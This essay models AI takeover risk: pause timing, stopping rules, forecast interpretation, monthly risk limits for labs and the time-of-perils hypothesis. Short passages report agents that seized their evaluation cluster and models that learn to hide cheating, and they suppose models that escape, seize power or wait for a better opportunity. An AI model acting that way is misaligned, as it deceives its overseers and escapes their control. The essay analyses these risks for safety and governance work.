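| Safety research at the end of takeoff, compared with the start | Knowledge that carries over | Best start, 18-month takeoff | Best start, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive | All | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Three times as productive | All | Month 0 | Month 0 |
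| Equally productive | Half | Month 2.1 | Month 21.3 |
| Three times as productive | Half | Month 9.2 | Month 26.1 |

With all knowledge carrying over and constant productivity, a pause at the start of the 18-month takeoff cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. In the bottom row, a pause at the start cuts it to 30 percent and a pause at the best time cuts it to 27 percent. That three-point difference grows to about six points in the 36-month takeoff. In the third row, waiting to pause lowers the risk by only 0.03 points for the 18-month takeoff and about one point for the 36-month one.

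The best pause date is therefore quite sensitive to assumptions that nobody can check. However, the penalty for pausing early is small in all four rows, while the penalty for pausing too late can be severe.

### The case for slowing down late

The AI Futures Project, whose judgments Gan used, nevertheless wants most of the extra time to come late in takeoff, when haste is riskier and smarter AI systems can help with governance and alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). It criticizes rules that hold capability research to a fixed share of computing power because these rules add time mainly at low levels of capability.

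In Gan's model, spending more time at low capability levels is an advantage. Gan compared several rules that each delay development by up to 12 months, roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need to catch up. One rule limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power and reserves 25 percent for safety. This spreads the delay over the takeoff period and lowers total risk by 59 points. Another rule, also proposed by the AI Futures Project, bars labs from using their newest models for AI research. Its delay falls mostly near the end of takeoff, and it lowers total risk by only 7 points.

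The two rules also require different amounts of safety spending, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Their ranking holds across the ten versions of the safety technology that Gan tried, though the gap varies. The rule on older models lowers risk by 36 points if safety research scales with the lab's total computing power, and by 30 points if danger continues after the takeoff period. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the same rule raises risk by 12 points, while the limit on research spending still lowers it by 15.

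By the formula above, a 12-month pause at month 15.1 reduces total risk more than one at the start only if safety research is more than about 4.1 times as productive by then. Tripling productivity by the end of takeoff isn't enough, because productivity would be only about 1.7 times its starting level by the middle of the capability scale.

Much of that requirement comes from the danger of standing still with a strong system, which the AI Futures Project doesn't want companies to do. If a company catches a model doing something clearly misaligned, such as trying to make the next model loyal to itself, the project wants the company to withdraw the model and wait for good safeguards. If withdrawal removed the state hazard completely, late research would need to be only 1.8 times as productive to match the early pause. A late slowdown is therefore much easier to defend for a company that can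 safely go back to an older system.

The AI Futures Project also gives reasons for slowing down early. A government that plans to wait for the Automated Coder may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether the milestone has arrived when AI passes a more dangerous one. Early limits set a precedent and give regulators practice. If security against theft is poor but improving, going full speed now could let a rival steal very capable models that a slower company would have had time to protect. However, slowing down before the Automated Coder lengthens the period before takeoff more than it lengthens takeoff itself.

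Late slowdowns can also raise total risk if a rival keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a scenario in which a second country starts six months behind the leader and doesn't slow down. In this scenario, a rule against using the newest models for research lowers the leader's own risk but raises the world's, as does a cap on the leader's monthly risk. Both rules slow the leader near the end, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability and add its own hazard. This result depends on assumed figures for how quickly the rival learns from the leader.

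### Waiting until the real system exists

Bostrom makes a different argument for a late pause. He calls the time before AGI is technically ready to deploy Phase 1, and any deliberate delay after that Phase 2. He expects moderate safety progress in Phase 1, because nobody yet knows which algorithms will lead to AGI and researchers have to work on theory and weaker systems.

Once the real system exists, researchers can test it in confined settings, look for failures while slowly increasing its abilities, and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of safety progress a "safety windfall". He expects very rapid gains for weeks or months (Phase 2a), then fast gains for about a year (2b) as researchers use up the easiest improvements. He then expects progress to return to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years (2c) and finally become very slow (2d).

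In most of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years at the start of Phase 2. If a decision-maker could also change the length of Phase 1, the best policy would often be to shorten it, to reach the benefits sooner.

This is nearly the opposite of pausing at the Automated Coder, and the two models rest on different assumptions about the waiting period. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause the catastrophe only when people launch it, so a finished but unlaunched AGI adds no AI risk in the main calculations. In Gan's model, a system is dangerous to operate from the day it exists, and a year spent with a near-final system can be disastrous. The timing of a pause therefore depends more on whether a lab can study an AGI-level system for a year without giving it a chance to escape than on the exact length of Bostrom's phases.

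Bostrom considers that near-AGI systems might raise other dangers during the wait, such as new bioweapons, drone swarms or a major war. If the background death rate doubles when AGI becomes available, his optimal pauses get somewhat shorter. But that rate is an average over everyone, and he doesn't include a growing chance that the unlaunched system itself takes over.

Waiting also gives developers information about the risk. In a further version of the model, the risk when AGI arrives is unknown and could be anything from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Even so, Bostrom finds that the best plan is now to base the launch date on the test results instead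 of fixing it in advance. The developer should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### A simple rule for when to stop waiting

A short calculation, following Damon Binder's (2021) approach as Bostrom summarizes it, gives the best length of a pause before a single launch. Suppose that launching today would cause a catastrophe with probability p, that safety research makes p fall at a rate g per year, and that other dangers cause an existential catastrophe at a constant hazard m per year. Suppose also that a successful launch ends all further risk.

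The chance of surviving both a wait of t years and the launch is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p)

Waiting slightly longer shrinks the first factor at a proportional rate of m. Meanwhile p falls by g × p per year, so the second factor grows at a proportional rate of g × p/(1 − p). Waiting pays as long as the growth is faster than the shrinkage. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal, m = g × p/(1 − p), and solving for p gives

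p = m/(m + g)

As in Gan's timing condition, the comparison is between the gain from learning and the hazard of waiting. Here the hazard, m, is constant, whereas Gan's rises with capability.

In the next table, launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls at 10 percent a year. The first two background hazards follow from McAleese's figures, the first excluding and the second including the risk from new technologies other than AI.

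| Background hazard per year | Launch when p has fallen to | Wait | Total risk, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.03% | 65 years | 0.2% |
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 31 years | 3.6% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 23 years | 6.4% |
| 2% | 16.7% | 1.8 years | 19.7% |
| 2.5% or more | 20% | None | 20% |

The recommended wait under the rule is about 23 years at a background hazard of 0.2 percent a year and less than two years at 2 percent. At the lower hazard, waiting removes more than two thirds of the total risk, while at the higher hazard it removes less than half a percentage point.

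The longest waits shouldn't be taken literally, because they are best only if safety research keeps up the same pace for decades. Faster progress doesn't always lengthen the best wait. At a background hazard of 0.2 percent, the best wait is 18 years if p falls by 1 percent a year, 23 years at 10 percent and about 8 years at 50 percent. If p falls by less than 0.8 percent a year, research is too slow to justify any wait.

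If progress comes in phases, the rule applies at each moment. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent when AGI arrives, falls to 10 percent in three months and to 4 percent a year later, and then falls by a tenth each year. At a background hazard of 2.5 percent a year, the developer should launch after 15 months, when the fast progress ends. At 0.2 percent a year, the developer should wait about seven more years.

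### Counting ordinary deaths

A background hazard of 2.5 percent a year is far above most estimates of existential risk from other sources, but it matches the ordinary death rate in Bostrom's model. He maximizes the expected years of life of people alive today, so deaths from heart disease during the wait count against delay, just as deaths in an AI catastrophe count against haste, although only the catastrophe is an existential risk.

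With a life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch, which is a death rate of about 0.07 percent a year, the stopping rule becomes

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + g)

where m₀ is the death rate before launch and m₁ the death rate after it. For a 20 percent launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year, this gives a wait of 8.1 months, the same as in Bostrom's results. (His 10 percent compounds once a year, so g is 0.105.) With the same launch risk, a person concerned only with existential risk would wait decades on McAleese's figures. Almost the entire difference comes from counting ordinary deaths.

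Bostrom varies how people value the extra years. The waits below all assume that launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What existing people value | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count 3 percent less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
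| Life after launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year adds less to a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

At an initial risk of 50 or 80 percent, the best choice in all versions is to wait for years. Bostrom's paper is therefore a weaker argument for haste than its abstract may suggest, at least for people who think the initial risk is high and safety research is progressing steadily. If research makes no progress, the best choice at a 50 percent risk is either to launch at once or never to launch, depending on how people value the future.

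The best wait also differs from person to person, which the average doesn't show. By the formula above, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait about four years in the 20 percent case, while someone with 10 years left should want no wait. Bostrom accepts this and argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch.

The most direct reply is that future people matter too. Bostrom bases his waits on the interests of people now alive, and a government that cares about later generations should use a much smaller m. In a note on the forum version, he explains that he had also planned to analyze which timing would minimize existential risk, but put it off because of the paper's length, and that an overall judgment would have to include other factors.

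Someone who cares only about existing people can still question the assumed death rate, because ordinary medicine might reduce it without AGI. Bostrom's example is a 90 percent fall in age-related mortality within five years, after which about as many people would die during a 50-year wait as now die in less than 10 years. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is several decades away. People could justify a longer wait even before mortality fell, as long as they could foresee the fall.

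A more practical objection to Bostrom's advice to hurry through Phase 1 is that it depends on a pause that may never happen. Suppose five more years of Phase 1 would cut the launch risk from 20 to 12 percent. A developer who skips those years and then pauses may end up with a risk below 12 percent because of the windfall. But one who skips them and launches immediately, because a competitor is about to, faces the full 20 percent. Bostrom expects the pause to be more open to deliberate choice than the date of AGI, which he thinks competition largely determines.

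Competition could also easily determine how the pause goes. In Gan's model of racing labs, each lab gains from arriving earlier and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less. A finished AGI would make the prize for launching first more immediate. Bostrom himself warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, for example if unused chips pile up and allow a sudden burst of progress afterwards.

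## Reading published forecasts and monthly risk limits

Gan's full-speed risk of 75 percent and Bostrom's launch risks of 20, 50 and 80 percent are starting assumptions, and the best length for a pause depends heavily on them. Published forecasts could replace them, but a reader first has to check what each forecaster was predicting. Two people who both answer "50 percent" may have different events, periods and conditions in mind.

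### What the forecasts describe

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 percent.

The question covered any cause, so a nuclear war that wiped out humanity would count as well as an AI takeover. It was also unconditional, so respondents had to allow for the chance that governments slow AI down or that highly capable AI never arrives. Respondents interpreted the event differently. One would not count a future in which AI systems ran the world but human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

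Most of these people work on existential risk because they already think it is serious, so their median is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Estimates vary far more in a wider group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate prediction records) estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37 percent.

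Other forecasts depend on how fast AI develops. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 percent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but he thinks the risk is exceptionally high even with realistic policies. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent estimate also assumes full-speed development and covers only the takeoff period.

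| Forecast | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 59 leaders, median 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Until 2100 | None |
| Forecasting tournament, one in a million to 37% | Extinction caused by AI | 2023 to 2100 | None |
| Christiano, about 50% | AI takeover | No end date | AI built as fast and as easily as possible |
| AI Futures Project, 75% | Irreversible AI takeover | Takeoff period, 18 months | Full speed |
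| AI Futures Project, about 40% | Irreversible AI takeover | Takeoff period | Limits on each company's risk |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Suppose someone accepts the 50 percent risk at full speed, thinks there is a 40 percent chance that development proceeds that way, and puts the risk at 10 percent otherwise. Their overall estimate is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26 percent, almost exactly the survey's median. A takeover also doesn't have to kill everyone. If one takeover in four led to extinction, a 50 percent chance of takeover would mean a 12.5 percent chance of extinction.

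The gap between Christiano's figure and the 75 percent is proportionally larger when both are expressed as hazard rates. If both applied to the same 18 months, their cumulative hazards would be 0.69 and 1.39, so the average hazard rate would be exactly twice as high for the 75 percent figure, at 7.7 percent a month compared with 3.9 percent.

### Turning a total into a rate

The survey's 25 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of H = 0.288. To convert this to an average hazard rate, the reader has to assume how long the dangerous period would last, because the respondents didn't say.

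| When the danger falls | Average hazard during that time |
|---|---|
| Evenly from 2026 to 2100 | 0.39% a year, or 0.032% a month |
| Evenly over ten years | 2.9% a year, or 0.24% a month |
| Within an 18-month takeoff period | 1.6% a month |

All three rows have the same total risk, but the hazard in the last row is about 49 times that in the first. The respondents gave 2033 as their median date for a 50 percent chance of AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. This suggests that many of them don't expect the danger to be spread evenly over the century, but it doesn't show how concentrated it would be.

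The 1.6 percent monthly hazard in the last row applies only once takeoff begins, not today, and it assumes that takeoff is certain to happen before 2100. If the chance of takeoff by then were 80 percent, the same 25 percent total would require a 31 percent risk during takeoff, or 2.1 percent a month.

Forecasters can also become more alarmed about the near future without raising their estimate of the total risk. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who worry about rogue superintelligence used to expect the worst of it perhaps a decade away and now expect it within a few years. Kokotajlo has said that rapid self-improvement by AI will probably come in 2027. Even in AI safety, it is still unusual to expect a disaster within months. If a forecaster keeps the total risk at 25 percent but spreads it over the next three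 years instead of the next ten, the average hazard rises from 2.9 to 9.6 percent a year.

Mother Jones reports that the most influential new evidence came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, although Anthropic redacted the most important data. Faster development is evidence that dangerous systems will arrive sooner. How dangerous they will be is a separate question that depends partly on how much safety research is done before they arrive.

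The spread in the table gives some support to critics of such numbers. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two longtime critics of environmental doom predictions argue that people should scrutinize the assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise claims about catastrophe, and that new risks usually resemble old ones more than alarmed people admit. They say they have no special expertise in AI. A monthly rate derived from a survey does look more precise than it is, but that doesn't show that the risk is low. A regulator who refuses to use any figure still has to decide whether a company may run a particular system next month.

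### A limit of 1 percent a month

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that regulators control the hazard rate directly. Independent assessors would get the same access as a company's employees and estimate the existential risk from its operations over a specific future period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and keep it below a limit, such as 1 percent a month. Assessors would have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure after it happens.

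A company could meet the limit by slowing down, withdrawing a model or using safer but less efficient algorithms. The group likes this flexibility because rules that only slow companies down don't reward them for making a given system safer. It concedes that the regime would take longer to prepare than simpler rules. Existing outside assessments, such as one by METR, contain no quantitative estimates of risk.

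In the group's example, an 18-month, full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent risk, which the regime would reduce to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group says that with three frontier companies, this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each company.

The 40 percent total corresponds to a cumulative hazard of H = 0.511, or 0.170 for each of the three companies. Spread over 18 months, that is 0.95 percent a month, so "roughly 1 percent" is correct if takeoff still lasts 18 months. But the regime is supposed to slow companies down. If it used the whole year that the group thinks China would need to catch up, takeoff would last 30 months, the figure that Gan also uses. Each company's risk would then have to average 0.57 percent a month to keep the total at 40 percent.

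The limit alone doesn't bound the total risk. The table gives the cumulative risk if every company stays exactly at 1 percent a month.

| Companies at the limit | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 11.3% | 16.5% | 25.9% | 45.1% |
| Three | 30.2% | 41.7% | 59.3% | 83.5% |
| Five | 45.1% | 59.3% | 77.7% | 95.0% |

Three companies would use up the 40 percent in 17 months. After 46 months they would reach 75 percent, the risk of the full-speed takeoff that the regime was meant to prevent. Companies might well spend most of that time close to the limit, since a company that slows only as much as the rule requires stays just below it. Two new competitors would add as much risk over 18 months as a 12-month delay would with three companies, unless the government lowered each company's limit when the new ones entered.

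The example relies on China to bound the duration, so the bound depends on how accurate the estimate of China's progress is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US closely, for example by learning from the outputs of American models. The second figure is close to the group's figure of about a year, though it measures the size of a gap and not the time needed to close it. If takeoff lasted 14 months longer than at full speed, the three companies would reach 61.7 percent.

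Adding the companies' hazards is right if each catastrophe starts with one company. If models from two companies took over together and assessors attributed the event to both, the sum would count it twice.

### Limits on the peak, the average and the step

The AI Futures Project notes that the early stages of takeoff might be less risky than the later ones, so the maximum monthly limit would be higher than the 1 percent average, which weakens the bound on total risk. For example, a company that runs at 0.5 percent a month for 15 months can run at 3.2 percent for the last three and still stay within its cumulative hazard of 0.170. If the regulator sets the legal maximum at 3.2 percent and three companies use it for all 18 months, the total risk is 82 percent, which is worse than at full speed.

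A regulator could avoid this by giving each company a budget of cumulative hazard for the whole takeoff period, as well as a monthly maximum. A budget of 0.170 for each of three companies limits the total risk to 40 percent whether takeoff lasts 18 months or 60. A company would have less reason to linger with a dangerous model, because every extra month would use up part of its budget. However, the assessors' estimates would have to be accurate enough to add up over years, and a company that used up its budget early would have to stop when stopping was hardest to enforce.

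A monthly limit also treats step risk more strictly than state risk. Suppose a company operates a model with a state hazard of 0.9 percent a month. It could train a safer replacement, but the training run carries a step risk of 3 percent. The limit permits the company to operate the old model for three years, at a cumulative risk of about 28 percent, but forbids the training run. The group recognizes a related weakness, that "myopic" assessments leave out some wider effects of AI development and may not reward long-term safety research.

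### One percent a month in aviation terms

For comparison, the AI Futures Project cites the Federal Aviation Administration's standard, which allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per aircraft flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1 percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, or roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit. Three companies, each at 1 percent a month, would together be at about 41,000 times the limit. If each of the three instead met the aviation standard for every hour of an 18-month takeoff, the total risk would be about 0.004 percent, or 1 in 25,000.

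The aviation limit applies to an hour of one aircraft's flight, while the AI limit applies to an hour of a whole company's operations. If 10,000 aircraft were in the air at once, each at the aviation limit, their combined hazard would be 10 in a million per hour, not far below the 14 in a million allowed to one AI company. But an air crash kills at most hundreds of people, and investigators can use what they learn from it to make later flights safer. The group points out that its limit would permit a 1 in 100 chance every month of humanity's permanent disempowerment and possibly its extinction.

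### The November proposals

By November 2026, members of the group were emphasizing computing power more than estimated risk. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes conditional from unconditional rules. A risk limit is conditional because it slows a company only when assessors judge its risk too high, whereas a rule that caps AI research at 10 percent of computing power throughout takeoff is unconditional. As a first step, Lifland proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that auditors verify the disclosures, which would help to enforce almost any rule.

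Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a 15 percent cap on capability research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid, self-reinforcing stage of AI progress by a year. They say this is most likely not enough to prevent AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable. If "most likely" means above 50 percent, the remaining risk is higher than the 40 percent in the August example. The two figures are compatible, because the group argued in August that a fixed cap on computing power reduces risk less than a well-run limit on risk.

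The most direct criticism of the August idea is *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published on the group's own blog. Westover opposes requiring a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to halt development if it can't. He argues that nobody currently knows how, even in theory, to make a compelling case that a highly capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgment under heavy commercial pressure, and companies might continue as before with official approval.

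He also objects that blocking dangerous deployments does not address other dangers, such as the theft of a company's algorithms before it deploys anything. For now, he would prefer rules like a ban on using models from the last six months for AI research, along with a program to develop a science of risk assessment.

This is more a change of order than a reversal. In August the group called the risk limit its best guess at the ideal regime, but warned that it needed preparation and that companies would pressure the assessors. Westover still thinks risk assessments should inform the pace of development. His objection to the estimates resembles the Breakthrough Journal's, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that companies should slow down before anyone can measure the risk well.

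A cap on computing power makes the duration of takeoff roughly predictable but lets the risk vary, while a risk limit, as Gan also observes, fixes the hazard but lets the duration vary. The total risk over takeoff is therefore not fixed under either rule.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay top-expert-dominating AI by a median of about 3.5 to 5 months, with a wide distribution. A 14-day period throughout takeoff would delay it by about four weeks.

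Lifland also argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. The August limit of 1 percent a month would be far too loose for such a slowdown. If takeoff lasted ten years and three companies kept the total risk to 5 percent, each could add an average of 0.014 percent a month, about a seventieth of that limit.

### When the hazard itself is unknown

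Assessors who disagree about the hazard can average their estimates, as the August proposal suggests. The average is nearly right for a single month but can be badly wrong over a long period.

Suppose the hazard is constant and equally likely to be 10 percent a month or zero. A catastrophe can happen only if it is 10 percent, in which case the risk over 18 months is 83.5 percent. That case has a probability of one half, so the cumulative risk is 41.7 percent. (This matches the result for three companies at 1 percent only by coincidence.) Using the average hazard of 5 percent a month instead gives H = 0.90 and a cumulative risk of 59.3 percent, which is too high. Over one month, the correct method gives 4.8 percent and the average gives 4.9.

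Forecasts should be combined by averaging their chances of survival, not their hazard rates. The survival curve e^(−λt) flattens as λ rises, so averaging different hazard rates first gives too low a chance of survival. The same rule applies to cumulative risks. If one forecaster gives a 10 percent risk and another 90 percent, a person who trusts them equally should say 50 percent, whereas averaging their cumulative hazards would give 70 percent.

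Peter Sozou worked out a case with a whole range of possible hazards in 1998. His subject was how to value a promised reward that might disappear before it arrives, when nobody knows the rate at which such rewards disappear. Suppose low hazards are more likely than high ones, with a probability density of (1/k) × e^(−λ/k), whose average is k. Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over this distribution gives

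S(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

With k at 5 percent a month, the risk over 18 months is 47.4 percent, between the two earlier answers. After t months without a catastrophe, a forecaster should expect a monthly hazard of k/(1 + kt), which falls from 5 percent at the start to 2.6 percent after 18 months. It falls slowly enough that H still grows without limit, so under this distribution the probability of surviving forever is zero. If the hazard instead has a 50 percent chance of being exactly zero, humanity has at least a 50 percent chance of surviving forever.

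The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument in the same year about discount rates, which economists use to reduce the value of future benefits. At a discount rate r, a benefit t years away is worth e^(−rt) times as much as the same benefit today, which is the same formula as survival under a constant hazard. If the right rate is unknown, economists should average these factors over the possible rates, and for the far future the result depends almost entirely on the lowest possible rate.

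Existential risk works the same way. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the hazard is 1 percent a month and a 10 percent chance that it is only 0.001 percent. The chance of surviving a century is 9.9 percent, nearly all of it from the low-hazard case. Using the average hazard would give about 0.002 percent. An estimate of humanity's long-term prospects can therefore depend largely on the probability assigned to the most optimistic hypothesis, even if that probability is low.

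All of this assumes that the hazard persists from month to month. If it were redrawn every month, as 10 percent or zero with equal probability, the risk over 18 months would be 58.4 percent, and the average hazard would be a good approximation.

### Disagreeing assessors and a monthly limit

The same arithmetic changes how to read the limit. Suppose nine of ten equally trusted assessors think a company's hazard is zero and the tenth thinks it is 10 percent a month. The average is 1 percent, so the company just meets the limit. If its activities stay the same for 18 months, its total risk is 8.3 percent, about half of the 16.5 percent that a known hazard of 1 percent a month would produce.

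The effect is stronger if three companies rely on the same safety methods, because the pessimistic assessor is then either right or wrong about all three. In that case their combined risk cannot exceed 10 percent, whereas three known hazards of 1 percent would give a combined risk of 41.7 percent.

The lower figures hold only if companies don't take more risk as the estimates fall. After 18 months without a catastrophe at one company, the pessimist's weight should fall from 10 percent to 1.8 percent and the average estimate from 1 percent to 0.18 percent. The company could then do things more than five times as dangerous and stay within the monthly limit. If assessors revise their estimates monthly and the company always uses the full limit, its hazard stays at 1 percent a month and its 18-month risk returns to 16.5 percent.

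### What surviving a stage shows

A forecaster who starts out thinking that hazards of zero and 10 percent a month are equally likely should shift toward zero as months pass without a catastrophe.

| Months survived | Credence in the dangerous case | Expected hazard per month | Risk up to this point, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 35% | 3.5% | 22.6% |
| 12 | 23% | 2.3% | 34.9% |
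| 18 | 14% | 1.4% | 41.7% |
| 36 | 3% | 0.3% | 48.6% |

The hazard itself hasn't changed in any row. It was always 10 percent or zero, and only the forecaster's knowledge has improved.

Survival is weak evidence about smaller hazards. If the dangerous case were 1 percent a month instead of 10, 18 months without a catastrophe would lower the credence in it only from 50 to 46 percent. A regulator also could not tell from the absence of catastrophe whether a company had kept to its monthly risk limit, because 18 safe months are only about 1.4 times as likely at 1 percent a month as at 3 percent.

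Gathering this evidence also means running the risk. The model in the earlier example has a hazard of 0.5 a month if its goals are dangerous. If the chance of dangerous goals were 20 percent instead of 10, five months of operation without incident would bring the expected hazard down from 10 percent a month to the 1 percent limit. But those five months would carry a risk of 18.4 percent, nearly all of the danger that the limit was meant to prevent. Tests in confinement are valuable because they can provide similar evidence at a lower risk.

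Surviving one stage lowers the estimated risk of the next only if the stages share a cause of danger. In an example with two consecutive 18-month stages, each stage's hazard is equally likely to be 10 percent a month or zero. If both stages have the same hazard, for instance because one training method either works or fails at every level, surviving the first stage cuts the estimated risk of the second from 41.7 to 11.8 percent. If the hazards are independent, the estimated risk of the second stage remains 41.7 percent whatever happened in the first. The total risk over both stages is 48.6 percent with a shared hazard and 66.1 percent with independent ones.

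A forecaster who is unsure which case applies can average the risks, weighted by the credence given to each case. With equal credence in each case after the first stage, the risk in the second stage is 26.8 percent.

Surviving the first stage is also no evidence about a danger that could not have appeared there. Suppose a developer's methods produce models that would seize power if they could, but the current models are too weak to try. The months will then be safe whether or not the methods are sound, so they are no evidence that the methods are sound. The same is true if a capable model would wait for a better opportunity. The AI Futures Project expects new algorithms and much more capable systems to change the situation rapidly during takeoff, which would make each stage a poor guide to the next when guidance matters most.

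An uneventful 18 months can count as evidence of safety from AI takeover, because people who had lost control would often still be alive to notice. The same inference is more doubtful for extinction. Nobody is left to record an extinction, so people who look back will always find that humanity survived, and one might conclude that survival is never evidence of safety.

Smaller incidents provide evidence about the risk beyond the fact that no catastrophe has happened. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation, in what became known as the Hugging Face hack. Christiano thinks the episode went almost the way a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The Breakthrough Journal piece finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and attributes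 their behavior to learned tactics.

The two readings could both be right, since a more capable model might repeat a learned tactic without wanting anything. The hazard of the next stage depends largely on whether developers can train the tactic away. Christiano warns that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In that case, a fall in detected incidents could mean either that the hazard has gone down or that the models have become better at hiding their cheating.

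## The time-of-perils model

The forecasts in the last section stop in 2100 or at the end of takeoff. The value of preventing a catastrophe before then also depends on the risk afterwards, because humanity gains little by surviving one catastrophe if another is likely to follow soon. Many people who worry about existential risk hold the time-of-perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

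### From Sagan to Ord

The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), which imagines a sequence of events that might happen on many planets. Intelligent life discovers science, quickly builds devices that can alter its world, and then either limits their use or perishes. The civilizations that set limits "safely pass through the time of perils". Sagan thought humanity was in such a period, lasting a few centuries. His list of dangers included global warming, damage to the ozone layer, nuclear and biological weapons, and the technology for deflecting asteroids. It did not include AI, but he expected people to discover further dangers of their own making.

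Sagan used the idea to argue against the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who assumed that people today don't live at a special time in human history. Gott calculated from the age of humanity alone that it would last at least 12 more years and at most 8 million, each with 97.5 percent confidence. Sagan replied that the present is special because the technology that lets humanity destroy itself arrived together with the technology for settling other worlds. He concluded that humanity's short-term prospects were worse than Gott had estimated, but that its long-term prospects were better if it survived this period.

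The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011) he called the present "the hinge of history" and wrote that humanity, if it acts wisely in the next few centuries, will survive its most dangerous and decisive period. MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) quotes both remarks and argues that the hinge claim is false. That claim is about importance rather than risk, so the present could be the most dangerous time in history without being the most important, for example if people alive now could do little about the danger.

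Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) added numerical estimates of the risk. The title is his name for the period since the invention of nuclear weapons, in which human-made risks far exceed natural ones. In the University of Oxford interview *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he put the chance that humanity doesn't get through the next hundred years at about 1 in 6.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, cites Ord's figure as the risk by 2100. Ord's figure covers the hundred years from 2020 to 2120, and at a constant hazard rate the risk by 2100 would be 13.6 percent. The difference is small compared with Ord's uncertainty. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord warned that his figures show only the right order of magnitude.

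### Three numbers

Sagan and Parfit described the dangerous period in words. Calculating with the hypothesis requires three numbers: the risk per century while the danger lasts (r), the number of dangerous centuries (N), and the risk per century afterwards (q).

Thorstad sets r at 20 percent "for concreteness", close to the 19 percent median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. He takes N to be several centuries. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog summary of his argument, he specifies that the risk must then drop to a "permanently low level". Someone can accept a high r and still reject the hypothesis because they expect the danger to last for thousands of years or never to fall very far.

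A century is a coarse unit of time for AI, since the 18-month takeoff period in earlier sections would fall within a single dangerous century in this model.

### The simple model

Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed a model in which the risk never falls, and Thorstad uses it as his starting point. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk, r. All catastrophes are extinctions, so nothing has value afterwards. The expected value of the future is then

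v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth 4v, the value of four centuries like this one. At a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth 999v.

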